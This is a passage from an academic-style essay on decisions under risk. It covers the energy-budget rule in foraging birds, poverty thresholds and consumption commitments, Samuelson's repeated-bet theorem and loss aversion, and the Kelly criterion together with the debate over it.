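where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average intake is enough, the numerator is positive and a smaller σ improves the bird's chances. If the average intake is too little, the numerator is negative and a larger σ improves them. A bird that expects to end one unit short has a 16% chance of survival when σ is 1 and a 31% chance when σ is 2. A bird that expects to end one unit over has an 84% chance with the steadier food and 69% with the more variable food.

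Under this rule, known as the energy-budget rule, an animal should gamble if it would starve on the average reward and play safe if it would survive on it. The derivation assumes only that surviving the night is what counts. The rule still holds if the bird can switch between foods during the day. Earlier in the day, the value of its reserves is then an S-shaped curve instead of a step, because a bird with low reserves may still catch up. Zhang and colleagues' player is always above L while she is playing, so a penalty at that threshold makes her careful. The bird, however, can be heading for a shortfall, in which case playing safe is the worse choice.

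Thomas Caraco and two colleagues ran the first direct test in 1980 on yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds. As *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes, one feeder always gave the same number of seeds, while the other gave a varying number with the same average. The birds' choices implied a concave utility function when food was plentiful and a convex one when it was scarce.

Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, repeated the test with four birds of a related species. In an aviary at 10°C, a junco needed about 765 millet seeds a day to maintain its weight. After feeding freely for the first 90 minutes of the day, it still needed 602. Caraco then varied how long the bird went without food and how fast it ate afterwards. In each experiment the bird had 24 training trials and then 25 free choices, for example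 between three seeds for certain and an even chance of none or six. He counted 18 or more choices of one dish as a preference.

| Energy budget | Hours without food | Seeds per hour afterwards | Experiments | Preferred constant | Preferred variable | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 120 | 34 | 26 | 2 | 6 |
| Balanced | 2 | 90 | 30 | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| Negative | 4 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 19 | 1 |

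Two of the birds went through all three conditions, so the switch can't be due to timid birds in one group and bold birds in another. The seeds and the averages were also the same.

The numbers fit the derivation less well than they first seem to. On the negative budget, a bird fed 60 seeds an hour for the remaining 4.5 hours would get 270 of the 602 seeds it needed. The variable dish never paid more than twice its average, so even a bird that won every time would get only 540, too few to balance its budget that day. Under the rule, it had reason to gamble only if it could survive the night on less than a balanced budget, or if it behaved as though larger wins were possible. Either may be true, since birds can draw on fat and had no way of knowing the experimenter's limits, but then the actual threshold was not 602 seeds.

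Later tests were much less favourable. Houston and Rosenström cite a count in which only 10 of 35 studies that manipulated the energy budget found the predicted switch. *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* also describes the support from a large literature as weak. The rule also has trouble with the order of choices. In a version with repeated choices, an animal never has reason to leave the variable food after a bad result, because the loss has made its shortfall worse. Yet rats tend to repeat a gamble after a win, and monkeys and people often drop one after a loss.

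Defenders of the rule can reply that experimenters misjudged the animals' natural circumstances. A second threshold, such as the reserves needed to breed, can make a moderately variable food the best choice, and Houston and Rosenström note that this could explain why rufous hummingbirds preferred one. Predators and disease can also make it worth gambling for a chance to breed today. These points are reasonable, but a model is hard to refute if researchers can add thresholds after seeing the results. The rule is mathematically sound, but the evidence that animals generally follow it is poor.

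### Basic needs and long leases

People seem to respond to thresholds more reliably, at least when an experimenter tells them where the threshold is. Du Buisson de Courson's thesis *The desperation threshold* (2026) reviews experiments in which people collect points and lose a payment if they fall short of a target. In one, three American adults chose between a button with a fixed yield and one with a risky yield. They favoured the fixed button when it would meet the target and switched to the risky one when it would not. Most of these studies found that the same person switched, which rules out a fixed trait as the explanation. The thesis also describes an experiment that varied both the target and the wording of the options. People gambled more when the options were described as losses, but falling short of what they needed had a considerably larger effect.

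Outside the laboratory, nobody tells people what target they have to reach. In *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025) surveyed 472 adults in France and the UK every month for up to a year. They asked whether people would prefer a 50% chance of 800 euros or a certain sum, which ranged from 100 to 700 euros. People refused every gamble in 34.7% of the responses with the lowest income relative to unavoidable costs (the bottom 5%), compared with 17.4% in the full sample. In the 5% of responses from people who felt least secure about money, home and work, 12% of the time they chose the gamble over a certain sum larger than its average payout of 400 euros, compared with 6% overall.

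Both extremes were more common among the poor, as we would expect if some of them are just above a threshold and others just below. More exactly, willingness to take risks should fall as resources shrink, then rise again below the threshold. That pattern appeared in only one of two statistical models, and only when the researchers measured how secure people felt. It could also arise if people who are panicking for some other reason both feel poorer and gamble more.

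de Courson and colleagues write that the taste for risk does not change at the threshold, although they put the threshold into the utility function itself. de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2026), in *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking*, trace the shape of that function to basic needs that people cannot meet in part. A tenant who pays 90% of her rent does not keep 90% of her home. On this account the landlord and the law decide where the step is, while how bad eviction would be for her remains a fact about her preferences.

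Commitments can have a similar effect on people who are nowhere near poverty. *Consumption Commitments and Risk Preferences* (Raj Chetty and Adam Szeidl, 2007) studies households that spend much of their income on things that are costly to change, above all housing. After a moderate loss, a household keeps its home and takes the whole cut out of food, clothes and other flexible spending. If it spends half of a 3,000-dollar income on rent, a 10% loss of income becomes a 20% cut in everything else. After a large enough loss, it moves and can then spread the cut more evenly. Chetty and Szeidl find that commitments make people more averse to moderate risks and can give them a reason to take gambles with large prizes. This would help explain why some people buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

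Andrew Postlewaite, Larry Samuelson and Dan Silverman, in *Consumption, Commitments and Preferences for Risk*, show that commitments can make even risk-neutral consumers care about risk. Suppose a woman's utility is the square root of the product of her housing spending and her other spending. If she can adjust both, she spends half her income on each, so her utility is half her income and she is risk-neutral. Now suppose she has signed a lease for 1,500 dollars a month and has an even chance of earning 2,500 or 3,500. Her expected utility falls from 1,500 to about 1,478, and she would give up about 43 dollars a month to earn a steady 3,000. The lease makes her cautious only because she already wanted housing and other goods in proportion, so the example replaces a preference about risk with one about how to spend money.

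Workers in this position may prefer a steady wage with a small risk of job loss over one that varies every month. They would give up the lease after a rare, large loss, but would be stuck with it through frequent, moderate ones.

### Telling position from taste

Following the same person over time helps, because it removes fixed differences between people. In *Risk Aversion and Wealth*, Paravisini and Rappoport did this with investors on a lending platform, estimating a risk-aversion coefficient from each investment. The median was 1.62 and the average 2.85, with large differences between investors. When the value of investors' homes fell, their risk aversion rose. The loss could have brought them closer to some threshold, or they could equally have had a fixed utility function with higher relative risk aversion at lower wealth, like the blend ln x − 1/x. Paravisini and Rappoport consider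 the result consistent with such a function. A change in wealth moves a person along her utility function and also changes her distance from her thresholds, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

The timing of income is more revealing. Akesaka and colleagues, cited by Du Buisson de Courson, found that older Americans who depended heavily on social security were willing to take more risk shortly before their payments arrived. This probably reflects the changing danger of running short, since a taste for risk is unlikely to follow the payment calendar. In the survey in France and the UK, people's answers about gambles were only moderately stable from month to month, which points the same way.

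The cleanest test of whether caution comes from position is to move the threshold while keeping wealth and odds fixed, as the button experiments did. A broker does something similar when it lowers the level at which it closes accounts. A trader should then stake more if the old level was making her cautious, but not if her caution was purely a matter of taste. If lowering the level further no longer changes her stake, and she has no lease or debt that would create another threshold, her stake reflects her own attitude to risk.

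## Repeating a bet whose gains and losses add

People may treat one bet and a series of bets differently even when no threshold is near. Paul Samuelson recounts the best-known case in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). Over lunch, he offered some colleagues a bet in which each could choose a side of a coin, then win $200 if that side came up and lose $100 if it did not. One colleague refused because he "would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but he was willing to make a hundred such bets because he would then be virtually sure to come out ahead.

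The stake never changes, so the results add. Each toss brings 50 dollars on average, with a standard deviation of 150. The total from n independent tosses averages 50n dollars, with a standard deviation of 150√n.

| Offer | Average gain ($) | Standard deviation ($) | Chance of a loss | Largest loss ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 toss | 50 | 150 | 50% | 100 |
| 2 tosses | 100 | 212 | 25% | 200 |
| 10 tosses | 500 | 474 | 17% | 1,000 |
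| 100 tosses | 5,000 | 1,500 | 0.04% | 10,000 |
| 100 tosses at a hundredth of the stakes | 50 | 15 | 0.04% | 100 |

The colleague would lose money on a hundred tosses only if he won 33 or fewer of them, and the chance of that is about 1 in 2,300.

### Samuelson's theorem

The colleague had assured Samuelson that he wanted to maximise expected utility. Samuelson replied that someone with that aim cannot look only at the chance of coming out ahead, because the unlikely but very large losses also count. He then proved that such a person must refuse the series if she would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could bring her to.

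The proof is another backward induction. Whatever she has won or lost before the hundredth toss, she would rather not make it, so a hundred tosses are worse for her than 99. For the same reason, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none. If w is her starting wealth and Sₙ is her total gain after n tosses, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u(w+S_n)]<\mathbb{E}[u(w+S_{n-1})]<\dots<\mathbb{E}[u(w+S_1)]<u(w).$$

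Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, doubts that backward induction suits a package of bets, because committing to nine tosses can change someone's attitude to a tenth. This concern is fair for people whose answer depends on their wealth, but Samuelson's premise excludes them. Under that premise, the inequality holds whether or not the player may stop early.

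Samuelson thought that his colleague had misunderstood the law of large numbers. With more tosses, the average gain per toss gets closer to 50 dollars, but the total becomes more uncertain. An insurance company that doubles the number of ships it insures also doubles the most it can lose. The company makes each owner safer only by sharing the risk among more owners. So the colleague should have asked for a hundred tosses at 2 dollars against 1, as in the last row of the table. Anyone with a smooth utility function will accept a favourable bet if the stakes are small enough.

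Perhaps the colleague was following a different rule and choosing whichever option was more likely to leave him better off. Samuelson considered this and found it did not fit, because the colleague also refused two tosses, which would have left him ahead three times out of four. The rule can also produce circular preferences. Take a bet X with a 51% chance of winning 10 dollars and a 49% chance of losing 1,000, and an independent bet Z with a 51% chance of losing 10 dollars and a 49% chance of winning 1,000. Someone following the rule prefers X to not betting, and not betting to Z. But Z gives a better result than X unless X wins and Z loses, which happens 26% of the time, so they also prefer Z to X.

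### Refusing at every level of wealth

The theorem is valid, but few people with ordinary preferences over wealth satisfy its premise. Someone with logarithmic utility accepts the single toss if (w + 200)(w − 100) is greater than w², which is true when her wealth w is above 200 dollars. Someone with η = 2 accepts it when her wealth is above 400 dollars.

A risk-averse person who refuses the toss at every level from 10,000 dollars below her present wealth to 20,000 above it must have a very strange utility function. Each refusal means that the next 200 dollars are worth less to her than the last 100. Since her marginal utility never rises with wealth, it must at least halve over those 300 dollars, and it must do so a hundred times across the whole range. Adding up the halvings shows that she would also refuse an even chance of winning 20,000 dollars or losing 450.

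Matthew Rabin generalised this kind of argument in 2000. *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* (Ert and Erev, 2013) cites an example from his work in which someone who turns down an even chance to win 11 dollars or lose 10 would also turn down an even chance to win a billion dollars or lose 100. Rabin's argument also assumes that the person refuses the small bet whatever her wealth.

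Samuelson warned about the premise in a footnote. If someone would accept the single toss when richer, and losses are not infinitely bad when she is poorer, a long series may be her best choice even though she refuses one toss today. Whelan checks whether this could reconcile the colleague's choices with maximising expected utility. Someone with isoelastic utility and 10,001 dollars refuses the single toss only if η is above 48, and accepts a hundred tosses only if η is below about 8.5. As a professor, the colleague probably earned at least 10,000 dollars a year, so Whelan concludes that he was either joking or not maximising expected utility. Accepting the hundred tosses was the more ordinary choice, so his refusal of the single toss is the one that needs explaining.

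### Utility functions that fit the colleague

Other economists have defended the colleague without giving up expected utility. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argues that accepting a long series of good bets, each of which one would reject on its own, is consistent with the theory and "quite usual". Whether a given person should accept the series depends on how bad large losses are for her compared with how unlikely they are.

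For Samuelson's coin, the chance of being L dollars down after any number of tosses is at most e^(−0.0048L), a bound that halves with every further 144 dollars of loss. Hammarlid (2002), in *When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles*, proves a general result which implies that a person accepts a long enough series of these tosses if some gain is worth having and the disutility of losses grows no faster than an exponential that takes more than 144 dollars to double. Under that condition, the probability of large losses falls faster with their size than their disutility grows.

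Whelan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for isoelastic utility. With η = 2, a person who must decide in advance needs wealth of at least 401 dollars to accept one toss, 435 to accept two and 1,103 to accept eleven, counting in whole dollars. Someone with logarithmic utility and 5,000 dollars reverses the colleague's choice, accepting one toss but refusing a hundred, because for her any chance of ending with nothing is infinitely bad.

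Ross and Whelan reach different results because they treat bankruptcy differently. Ross's conditions limit how bad very large losses can be and allow wealth to become negative. Whelan excludes bets that could leave a person with negative wealth, because he counts future earnings as part of wealth and debts usually have to be paid from those earnings. Whether repetition makes a good bet more acceptable therefore depends partly on what happens to people who cannot pay their debts.

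A kink in the utility function can also produce the colleague's pattern. Whelan credits examples of this kind to Amos Tversky and Maya Bar-Hillel, who published theirs in 1983, and to Lars Tyge Nielsen. Suppose that every dollar above a person's present wealth is worth 1 to her and every dollar below it is worth 2.5. One toss is then worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250 = −25, so she refuses. Two tosses give her a one-half chance of winning 100, a one-quarter chance of winning 400 and a one-quarter chance of losing 200. They are worth 50 + 100 − 125 = 25, so she accepts. Her utility function is legitimate, but she refuses the single toss only when her wealth is within about 33 dollars of the kink. Samuelson had anticipated this defence too. He noted that one could give such a person a little money (34 dollars would be enough in this example) to move her away from the kink, and then offer the bet again.

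The colleague would have a better defence if he could stop when he liked. Whelan cites Gollier's 1996 proof that when people become less averse to a given bet as they get richer, the option of further bets can make the first one acceptable. Someone with logarithmic utility and 190 dollars refuses a single toss. If she may toss again after a win, she should accept, because she would welcome a second toss with 390 dollars and can quit after a loss. Her willingness to accept, like the tenant's, comes from the policies open to her. But Samuelson's offer bound the player to all hundred tosses, and a player who stops early cannot rely on the law of large numbers.

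Lola Lopes, a psychologist whom Whelan also cites, called the colleague's counter-offer "eminently sensible" and saw the story as evidence against expected utility theory. Her view has some appeal, because a single toss pays 200 dollars or costs 100, never the average gain of 50, and an average seems to matter more to someone who will toss often. People also seem to follow averages more closely when a bet repeats. In *Moderation of Preference Reversals in the Long Run* (1990), Wedell and Bockenholt asked people to choose between pairs of lotteries and to set a selling price for each lottery. With a single play, people tended to choose the lottery that was more likely to win but put a lower price on it. These reversals were less common when the lotteries were played 10 or 100 times.

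Lopes's view is weaker, however, as an argument about how people ought to choose. The axioms behind expected utility already concern single choices, so anyone who exempts single bets from the theory has to say which axiom they reject. The colleague accepted the theory and so could not use this defence.

### Loss aversion and narrow bracketing

A more common explanation relies on the colleague's own words. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually their present situation, and give losses more weight, which is called *loss aversion*. The kinked function above has the right shape, but the kink now moves with the person's reference point. Giving her 34 dollars no longer helps, because she soon sees the larger sum as her starting point.

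With a moving reference point, the value she places on the bets depends on which results she adds up before judging them. Someone who judges each toss separately is *bracketing narrowly*. If she does this and weighs losses 2.5 times as heavily as gains, each toss is worth −25 to her and a hundred are worth −2,500. If she keeps the same weights but brackets broadly, adding up all hundred results before comparing the total with her starting wealth, the series is worth about +5,000, because an overall loss almost never happens.

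This also shows where Samuelson's proof fails to apply. The colleague may well refuse a single toss at every level of wealth, because he measures each result from his wealth at the time. That would be very strange in someone with a fixed utility of final wealth. When he considers the whole series, he measures the total from his wealth at the start. He therefore judges the last toss of the series differently from a toss on its own, whereas the induction assumes he judges them the same way.

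He refused two tosses, so if he judged them together and valued money in this simple way, he must have weighed losses at least three times as heavily as gains. With a weight between three and five, he would have refused two tosses and accepted three. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated this weight at 2.25, which implies refusing one toss and accepting two.

The explanation relies partly on a preference, the extra weight he gives to losses, which nothing about the coin explains. Given that weight, arithmetic explains why one toss is unattractive and a hundred are attractive, provided he judges the hundred as a single package. But neither his preference nor the coin determines which bets he judges together. He presumably expected to face many other small, favourable risks in his life. If he had grouped Samuelson's toss with those, his reasoning about the hundred would have favoured accepting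 it.

### Evidence from repeated gambles

Most people answer such offers much as the colleague did. In 1992, Donald Redelmeier and Tversky asked people whether they would play a gamble with an even chance of winning 2,000 dollars or losing 500. Ert and Erev report that 45% would play it once. *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* cites Redelmeier and Tversky's paper and seven others for the finding that people accept favourable bets more often when they can play several times.

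But many people also refuse the series, which the colleague did not. In *Risk Aversion or Myopia?* (1999), Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler found that many of these people accepted once they saw the probabilities of the possible totals. The bet had not changed, and there is no reason to think that their goals had. Some may have misjudged the odds. In *Investment Decisions and Time Horizon* (2005), Klos, Weber and Weber asked business students about gambles played once, 5 times or 50 times, and found systematic mistakes in their estimates of the results. The students knew that the total would vary more with more plays, but how risky they found a gamble depended more on how likely they thought a loss was. Showing people the probabilities may therefore have corrected their beliefs about the odds as well as led them to consider the plays together.

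The weight on losses also varies with the wording of the question. When Ert and Erev presented Redelmeier and Tversky's gamble as a choice between the gamble and zero dollars for certain, 78% took the gamble. They also offered students an even chance of winning or losing 10 shekels of real money. When they stated the amount as 1,000 agoras, the same sum, 32% agreed to play when asked "Do you want to play?" and 49% chose the gamble over a certain zero when asked "Which do you prefer?" When they stated it in shekels, about half took the gamble under either wording. The outcomes and odds are the same under both questions, so if loss aversion is a basic preference, it is not a very stable one.

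### Investing one round at a time

Benartzi and Thaler had earlier used the same idea to explain why American stocks had returned so much more than safe government bills, about 7% a year after inflation against less than 1%. Ordinary risk aversion would have to be implausibly strong to account for the difference. In *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle* (1993), they suggest that investors are averse to losses and judge their portfolios often, even when saving for a distant retirement. They call this combination *myopic loss aversion*. In their simulations, earlier estimates of loss aversion fit the historical returns if investors judge their results about once a year. The explanation could therefore work, but the simulations do not show that investors actually think this way.

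Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters tested the idea in 1997. In each of nine rounds, 84 people received a new sum of money and decided how much of it to bet. They had a one-in-three chance of winning two and a half times their stake and otherwise lost it. One group chose a stake and saw the result every round, while the other chose a stake for three rounds at a time and saw the three results together. The bet loses money two times out of three in a single round, but only 30% of the time over three rounds with the same stake. Someone who gives losses between 1.25 and about 1.56 times the weight of gains will therefore refuse the bet if she judges each round separately and accept it if she judges three together. The group that chose for three rounds at a time bet more, by 0.64 standard deviations.

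Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk-Taking?*, tested whether this holds outside the laboratory. They gave 597 American adults 325 dollars each to invest in four real funds for a year. Some saw their returns every week and others every six months, but seeing them less often did not lead people to hold more stocks. In a follow-up experiment, they reproduced Gneezy and Potters's result with the original bet. The effect disappeared when they changed the returns to a gain of 25% or a loss of 10%, and also when people had to wait weeks for the outcomes.

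In theory, the milder returns should not have mattered much, because dividing every gain and loss by ten leaves the two critical weights on losses unchanged. In *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking* (2024), Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger repeated the experiment with 2,245 students and six versions of the bet. With the original bet, those who chose for three rounds at a time invested 11.5 percentage points more. With Beshears and colleagues' milder bet, where gains also compounded, they invested 7.8 points more, and 12 points more when that bet ran for thirty rounds. The effect appeared in all six versions. Beshears and colleagues had only about 40 people in each group of their follow-up, too few to detect a difference of 7.8 points reliably, so their failure to find one is only weak evidence against the effect.

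Their year-long study is harder to dismiss, since it could rule out increases of more than two to four percentage points. *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion* (Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger, 2025) may explain its result. It reports two large studies that separately varied how often people saw their results and how often they could change their investments. The freedom to change investments accounted for most of the effect. In the year-long study, everyone could move money between funds at any time, and only the reports differed. If the 2025 result is right, changing the reports alone should have done little. A field experiment by Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016), which Schwaiger and colleagues cite, did find myopic loss aversion among professional traders at their ordinary work.

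The 2025 result also makes it harder to explain the behaviour by the structure of the problem alone. The freedom to revise is valuable to someone who maximises expected utility, and it can be a reason to take more risk, as it was for the woman with 190 dollars. In these experiments, however, people with more freedom took less risk. Charness and Gneezy (2010), in *Portfolio choice and risk attitudes*, found that people would pay for this freedom and invested less once they had it.

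Bracketing also applies to existing wealth. An earlier study compared Danes' choices between lotteries with official records of their wealth and found that they judged the experimental payoffs in isolation. Gu, Walker and Yoo (2025), in *Narrow framing in risk aversion experiments*, reproduced this with data from three experiments on a representative Dutch sample. The result held for both wealth and income, personal and household, regardless of the size of the stakes or how the experimenters asked. People who added their winnings to their existing wealth would be almost risk-neutral about most laboratory bets, as Samuelson's argument about small stakes implies. The caution that experimenters measure is therefore mostly an attitude to the bet taken alone, and a utility function fitted to it is a poor guide to how a person would rank final levels of wealth.

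## Repeating a bet whose gains and losses compound

Samuelson's colleague would have risked the same 100 dollars on every toss. If a player instead stakes a share of her current wealth, each result multiplies her wealth. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out which share makes wealth grow fastest. His example is a gambler who learns the results of baseball games over a private wire while he can still bet at the original odds. If the wire is always right, the gambler can stake everything and double his money each time. If it is sometimes wrong, staking everything each time still gives the highest expected wealth, but he will eventually go broke.

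### The stake that grows fastest

Take the coin that adds 50% to the amount staked on heads and removes 40% of it on tails. A player who stakes a fraction f of her wealth in each of n rounds, and gets H heads and T tails, multiplies her wealth by

$$(1+0.5f)^{H}\,(1-0.4f)^{T}.$$

The logarithm turns this product into a sum. Over many rounds the shares of heads and tails both approach one half, by the law of large numbers, so the average growth of log wealth per round approaches

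$$g(f)=\tfrac12\ln(1+0.5f)+\tfrac12\ln(1-0.4f).$$

The derivative of g(f) is zero at the maximum, so 0.25/(1 + 0.5f) = 0.2/(1 − 0.4f), which gives f = 0.25, the Kelly fraction. The same stake maximizes expected logarithmic utility because g(f) is also the expected logarithm of one round's growth factor.

*Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing* (Ziemba and MacLean, 2011) gives the fraction of wealth to risk as (Bp − (1 − p))/B for a bet that wins B dollars with probability p for each dollar it can lose. Gamblers often remember this formula as "edge over odds". The coin wins 50 cents for every 40 it can lose, so B is 1.25 and the player should risk 10% of her wealth. She loses only 40% of her stake on tails, so she should stake 25% of her wealth.

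The table compares four stakes over 100 rounds. Final wealth is a multiple of starting wealth.

| Share staked | Typical growth per round | Mean final wealth | Median final wealth | Chance of ending above the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.47% | 1.86 | 1.59 | 82% |
| 25% | 0.62% | 3.46 | 1.86 | 69% |
| 50% | 0% | 11.8 | 1.00 | 46% |
| 100% | −5.1% | 131.5 | 0.005 | 14% |

Mean wealth keeps rising with the stake, but median wealth peaks at a stake of 25%, the Kelly fraction. At 50%, a head and a tail multiply wealth by 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, so the median player ends where she started. Ziemba and MacLean give the general rule that typical growth falls to about zero at twice the Kelly fraction.

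A player who stakes half the Kelly fraction is more likely to end above her starting wealth than one who stakes the full fraction. When Kelly writes of getting ahead, he means ahead of another gambler who bets on the same events.

### What the theorems prove, and against whom

Kelly compares two gamblers who play forever, each staking a fixed fraction of their wealth. With probability one, the gambler who stakes the Kelly fraction eventually gets ahead and stays ahead, because his growth rate is higher, though this can take a while. Against a rival who stakes half her wealth on the coin, a Kelly bettor is ahead with probability 69% after 100 tosses and 96% after 1,000.

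Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, extended the result to rivals who change their stakes from round to round. He assumed that money is infinitely divisible and that the rounds are independent, with the same odds and a finite number of possible results. If the rival never risks everything, and the total expected log growth the rival gives up increases without limit, then with probability one the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the rival's also increases without limit.

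A rival who departs from the Kelly fraction only for a time can stay ahead forever. She could vary her stakes until she is 1% richer than the Kelly bettor and then copy his bets. With this coin, her chance of success can be as close as she likes to 1/1.01, or about 99%, but she then has about a 1% chance of falling very far behind. Her chance of success cannot be higher than 1/1.01 because the ratio of any rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's has an expected value of at most 1.

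Finkelstein and Whitley (1981), in *Optimal strategies for repeated games*, prove this limit on the expected ratio for any finite number of rounds and a much wider range of bets. They also point out that many other policies reach the limit. If a player stakes everything on the coin, the expected ratio of her wealth to the Kelly bettor's after 100 rounds is exactly 1, although her median wealth is less than a three-hundredth of his. The inverse ratio, his wealth divided by hers, averages about 130,000. Finkelstein and Whitley prove that this inverse ratio always averages more than 1 unless the two players bet in the same way.

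They also object to comparing policies by growth rate alone. A fortune that stays at 1 and a fortune that grows like e^√n after n rounds both have a long-run growth rate of zero per round, because √n/n shrinks to zero. Few people would be indifferent between them.

Breiman's other main theorem is about how quickly a player reaches a target level of wealth. As the target grows, any advantage another policy could have over Kelly betting in the expected number of rounds shrinks to zero. The theorem needs a further technical condition on the possible returns, which the coin satisfies at the Kelly fraction. Multiplying wealth by 100 takes about 750 rounds on average at a stake of 25%, and nearly 1,000 at 12.5%. At 50%, the player is certain to reach the target eventually, but the expected number of rounds is infinite. If she stakes everything, her chance of ever reaching it is less than one in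 ten.

A player with wealth w who bets the Kelly fraction needs about ln(G/w)/0.0062 rounds to reach a distant target G. If she wants to reach G and minds every round of waiting equally, the utility function derived from this goal is approximately logarithmic in her present wealth, even if she values the second million as much as the first.

When the coin is fair and the number of rounds is even, the median player gets equal numbers of heads and tails, so staking the fixed fraction of her wealth that maximises growth also maximises her final wealth. Ethier (2004) proved more generally that Kelly betting maximises the median, a result he had earlier shown only for long series. This result does not extend to policies that vary the fraction staked. For example, a player with 100 dollars and two tosses could stake about 45 dollars, stop if she wins, and stake everything if she loses. She would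 end with about 123 dollars three times out of four and 49 otherwise, so her median would be about 123 dollars, compared with 101.25 for the Kelly bettor.

### Beating an opponent

In a betting contest with a fixed number of rounds, a rival can beat a Kelly bettor more than half the time, although Kelly's theorem may suggest otherwise. With two tosses of the coin, she can stake 26% on the first, then 25% after heads or 30% after tails. She finishes ahead of the Kelly bettor unless both tosses are tails, so she wins three times out of four. Her winning margins are small, and her loss after two tails is a little larger than his.

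*Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment* (Bell and Cover, 1980, reprinted 2011) solves a game in which each player wants only to finish with more money than the other. Both players may randomise how much they invest, as long as the average is no more than their starting capital. The best policy is to multiply the capital by a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, then invest the resulting amount in the portfolio with the highest expected logarithm of return. If a rival's wealth would be W times that of an ordinary Kelly bettor, the rival wins when the random number is below W, which happens with probability at most W/2. Since W averages at most 1, the rival wins at most half the time.

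Bell and Cover (1988), in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios*, extend this to any contest in which a player's payoff rises with the ratio of her final wealth to her opponent's. She should choose the same portfolio for every such payoff, although how she should randomise depends on the payoff. The result holds for one round or many, even if returns are correlated over time, provided both players know the odds.

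So a desire to win can justify the Kelly portfolio even for a single bet. But the player in the 1980 game has a 5% chance of losing at least 90% of her money before the first toss, so someone who cared about her wealth as well as her rank would have good reason to refuse.

### From getting ahead to what one ought to do

Many people treat the long-run theorems as a reason to bet the Kelly fraction. Their argument needs two premises:

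1. In a long enough series, a Kelly bettor almost surely ends ahead of anyone who keeps staking a different fraction.
2. One ought to prefer a policy that almost surely ends ahead.
3. Therefore, one ought to bet the Kelly fraction.

Kelly proved the first premise. The second is a preference between policies, and it does not follow from the coin or the law of large numbers. Kelly acknowledged that if play stopped after a fixed number of bets, the right stake would depend on how the gambler valued being broke or having a fortune. For endless play, he cited the theorem and assumed that the gambler wants the highest growth rate.

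He was nevertheless right that he had not assumed logarithmic utility. He says the logarithm appears because it "is additive in repeated bets", so the law of large numbers applies to it. In his example, a gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This gambler should maximise his expected money on each bet, and with probability one he will get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently. The same wish to end ahead therefore leads to a linear rule when gains add and a logarithmic rule when they compound. Finkelstein and Whitley complain that economists who knew about logarithmic utility could easily miss this.

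Kelly's argument explains why the rule changes with the bet structure, but only for someone who wants to end ahead. Samuelson did not accept that everyone should want this. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted 2011), he argued against the belief that, in a long series, maximising expected log growth comes close to maximising the expected utility of final wealth. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted 2011), he granted that someone who maximises log wealth will, with odds that approach one, "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk", but he saw no reason to change those tastes.

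The player who stakes half her wealth shows why. Half is the best stake for someone with square-root utility (η = 0.5). To her, a hundred rounds at that stake are as good as receiving 3.46 times her starting wealth for certain, while a hundred rounds at the Kelly fraction are as good as receiving only 2.54 times. Her preference grows stronger with more rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the Kelly bettor is ahead of her with probability 96%, but by her utility function his policy is worth only about 1/22 as much as hers. She accepts a median that never rises because she cares enough about the rare, enormous wins.

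A more cautious player can also reject the Kelly fraction. If her utility is −1/x (η = 2), one round at the Kelly stake of 25% leaves her expected utility unchanged, because the average of 1/1.125 and 1/0.9 is 1. A thousand rounds at that stake are therefore no better for her than not playing. At a stake of 12.5%, a hundred rounds are worth as much to her as having 1.36 times her starting wealth for certain.

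Samuelson used the same two utility functions in letters to the financial mathematician William Ziemba. He gave square-root utility to an investor called Tom, logarithmic utility to Dick and −1/x to Harriet. If Dick persuades the others to copy his stake, they are worse off by their own standards after one round. Samuelson asked whether this harm would disappear after enough further rounds, and answered that "No such Limit Theorem is valid."

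### Ziemba's answer

Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, agrees that Kelly betting maximises expected utility only for logarithmic utility, and that even a very long run of good bets can end badly. He illustrates this with 1,000 simulations of a gambler who starts with 1,000 dollars and makes 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake.

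| Policy | Lowest final wealth ($) | Median ($) | Runs above $1,000 | Runs above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly fraction | 18 | 17,269 | 870 | 166 |
| Half the Kelly fraction | 145 | 8,043 | 954 | 1 |

Ziemba defends Kelly betting mainly on practical grounds. He thinks it works well for people who can make many similar, favourable bets, and recommends a smaller stake to those who want more security. Uncertainty about the odds is also a reason to stake less, whatever the player's tastes. If the coin lands heads 47.2% of the time instead of 50%, the Kelly fraction is only about 12.5%, and a player who stakes 25% has a typical growth rate of zero.

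He also names successful investors, including Warren Buffett and George Soros, whose concentrated portfolios look like those of Kelly bettors. He admits he has no direct proof that they bet this way. Since he chose them for their success, their records are also weak evidence about how often such a policy fails.

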